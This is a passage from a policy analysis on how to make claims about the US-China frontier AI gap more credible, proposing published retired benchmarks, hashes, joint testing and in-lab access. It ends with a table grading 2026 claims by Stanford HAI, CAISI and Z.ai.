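Restricted models cause a similar problem, since most outside evaluators had no way to check the scores that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.

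Evaluators can describe a private test without compromising it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues found that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One sample question, with dangerous details removed, would have helped. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. CAISI said in May 2026 that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

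The public would have stronger evidence if evaluators published their tests after retiring them. Outsiders could then look for faulty questions, check the marking and rerun the models that are still available. This would come too late to correct the first headlines, but evaluators would have a reason to write questions carefully if they knew others would eventually read them. Before using a test, they could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its files. Outsiders could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results.

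The main drawback is that the evaluator has to keep writing new tasks of about the same difficulty, or scores from different years won't be comparable. Publishing only a random half of each set would reduce this work and help detect contamination. If a later model scored 80% on the published half and 65% on the private half, it had probably trained on the published questions.

Joint testing by several governments makes it harder for one government to tilt the results. CAISI needs this check because its areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI helped, but Britain is an American ally. China is not in the international network, so even an assessment by all ten members could look one-sided in Beijing.

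A test would be more convincing if American and Chinese experts each wrote half the tasks and a third country ran them all. If both halves showed the same gap, neither side could easily blame biased tasks. This might work for mathematics or programming, but neither government is likely to give its rival new hacking tasks.

Outside evaluators working inside laboratories could test models that the public can't use. CAISI already has some of this access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

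This kind of access gives the government a better view of the American frontier, but the public benefits only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find. The laboratory also controls access to the model, so an evaluator may hesitate to criticise the laboratory. The access would have to cover both countries, because if evaluators could test unreleased American models but only released Chinese ones, the measured gap would grow even if nothing had changed in either country's laboratories.

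Technical methods may eventually let an evaluator test a model without seeing the model or revealing the test to its developer. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on methods for confidential evaluation in March 2026. NIST has also opened a service that tests volunteers' models on data it keeps private, but *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only image-analysis tasks so far.

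Publishing retired tests is the best place to start, because an evaluator can do it alone and without a company's permission. Joint testing would build more trust between countries, but only access inside laboratories would cover unreleased models.

### How well do three public claims meet the requirements?

The table grades how well the published evidence supported three claims from 2026: Stanford HAI's statement in April that the gap had "effectively closed", CAISI's estimate in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and Z.ai's result in August that put GLM-5.3 ahead on CyberGym. The grades don't measure whether the claims were true.

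| Requirement | Stanford HAI | CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated meaning | Partly: a small rating gap, but how small is "closed"? | Yes: a time lag | Yes: a higher score on one test |
| Suite fixed in advance | Partly: Arena's users choose the tasks | Yes, by its own account | Not shown |
| Held-out tasks | Partly: new requests, but developers get some of the data | Yes: two of nine benchmarks | No |
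| Matched, disclosed conditions | Partly: same website, public versions | Partly: same harness and budget, safeguards not stated | No: probably two companies' tests |
| Uncertainty intervals | Partly: for ratings | Partly: for scores, not for the lag | No |
| Several domains | Partly: mixed requests, one rating | Yes: five | No: cybersecurity only |
| Disinterested replication | Partly: neither Stanford nor Arena develops the models | Partly: Epoch AI's index gives a similar lag | No |
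| Persistence | Partly: small gaps in early 2025 and early 2026 | Partly: a later model also trailed, on changed tests | No: one release |

CAISI's claim has the best support. Without running another test, CAISI could have fixed two of the claim's weaknesses by giving an uncertainty interval for its eight-month estimate and stating which safeguards were active. Its July report on GLM-5.2 did describe the safeguards.

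Stanford's evidence is better than its row of "partly" ratings suggests if the claim is only that users find the best models about equally good, but Stanford's wording was much broader. Z.ai's evidence meets the fewest requirements, but its claim was also the narrowest. An outside evaluator could test most of that claim by running GLM-5.3's published weights on CyberGym, but would also need access to Mythos 5 to check the comparison between the two models.
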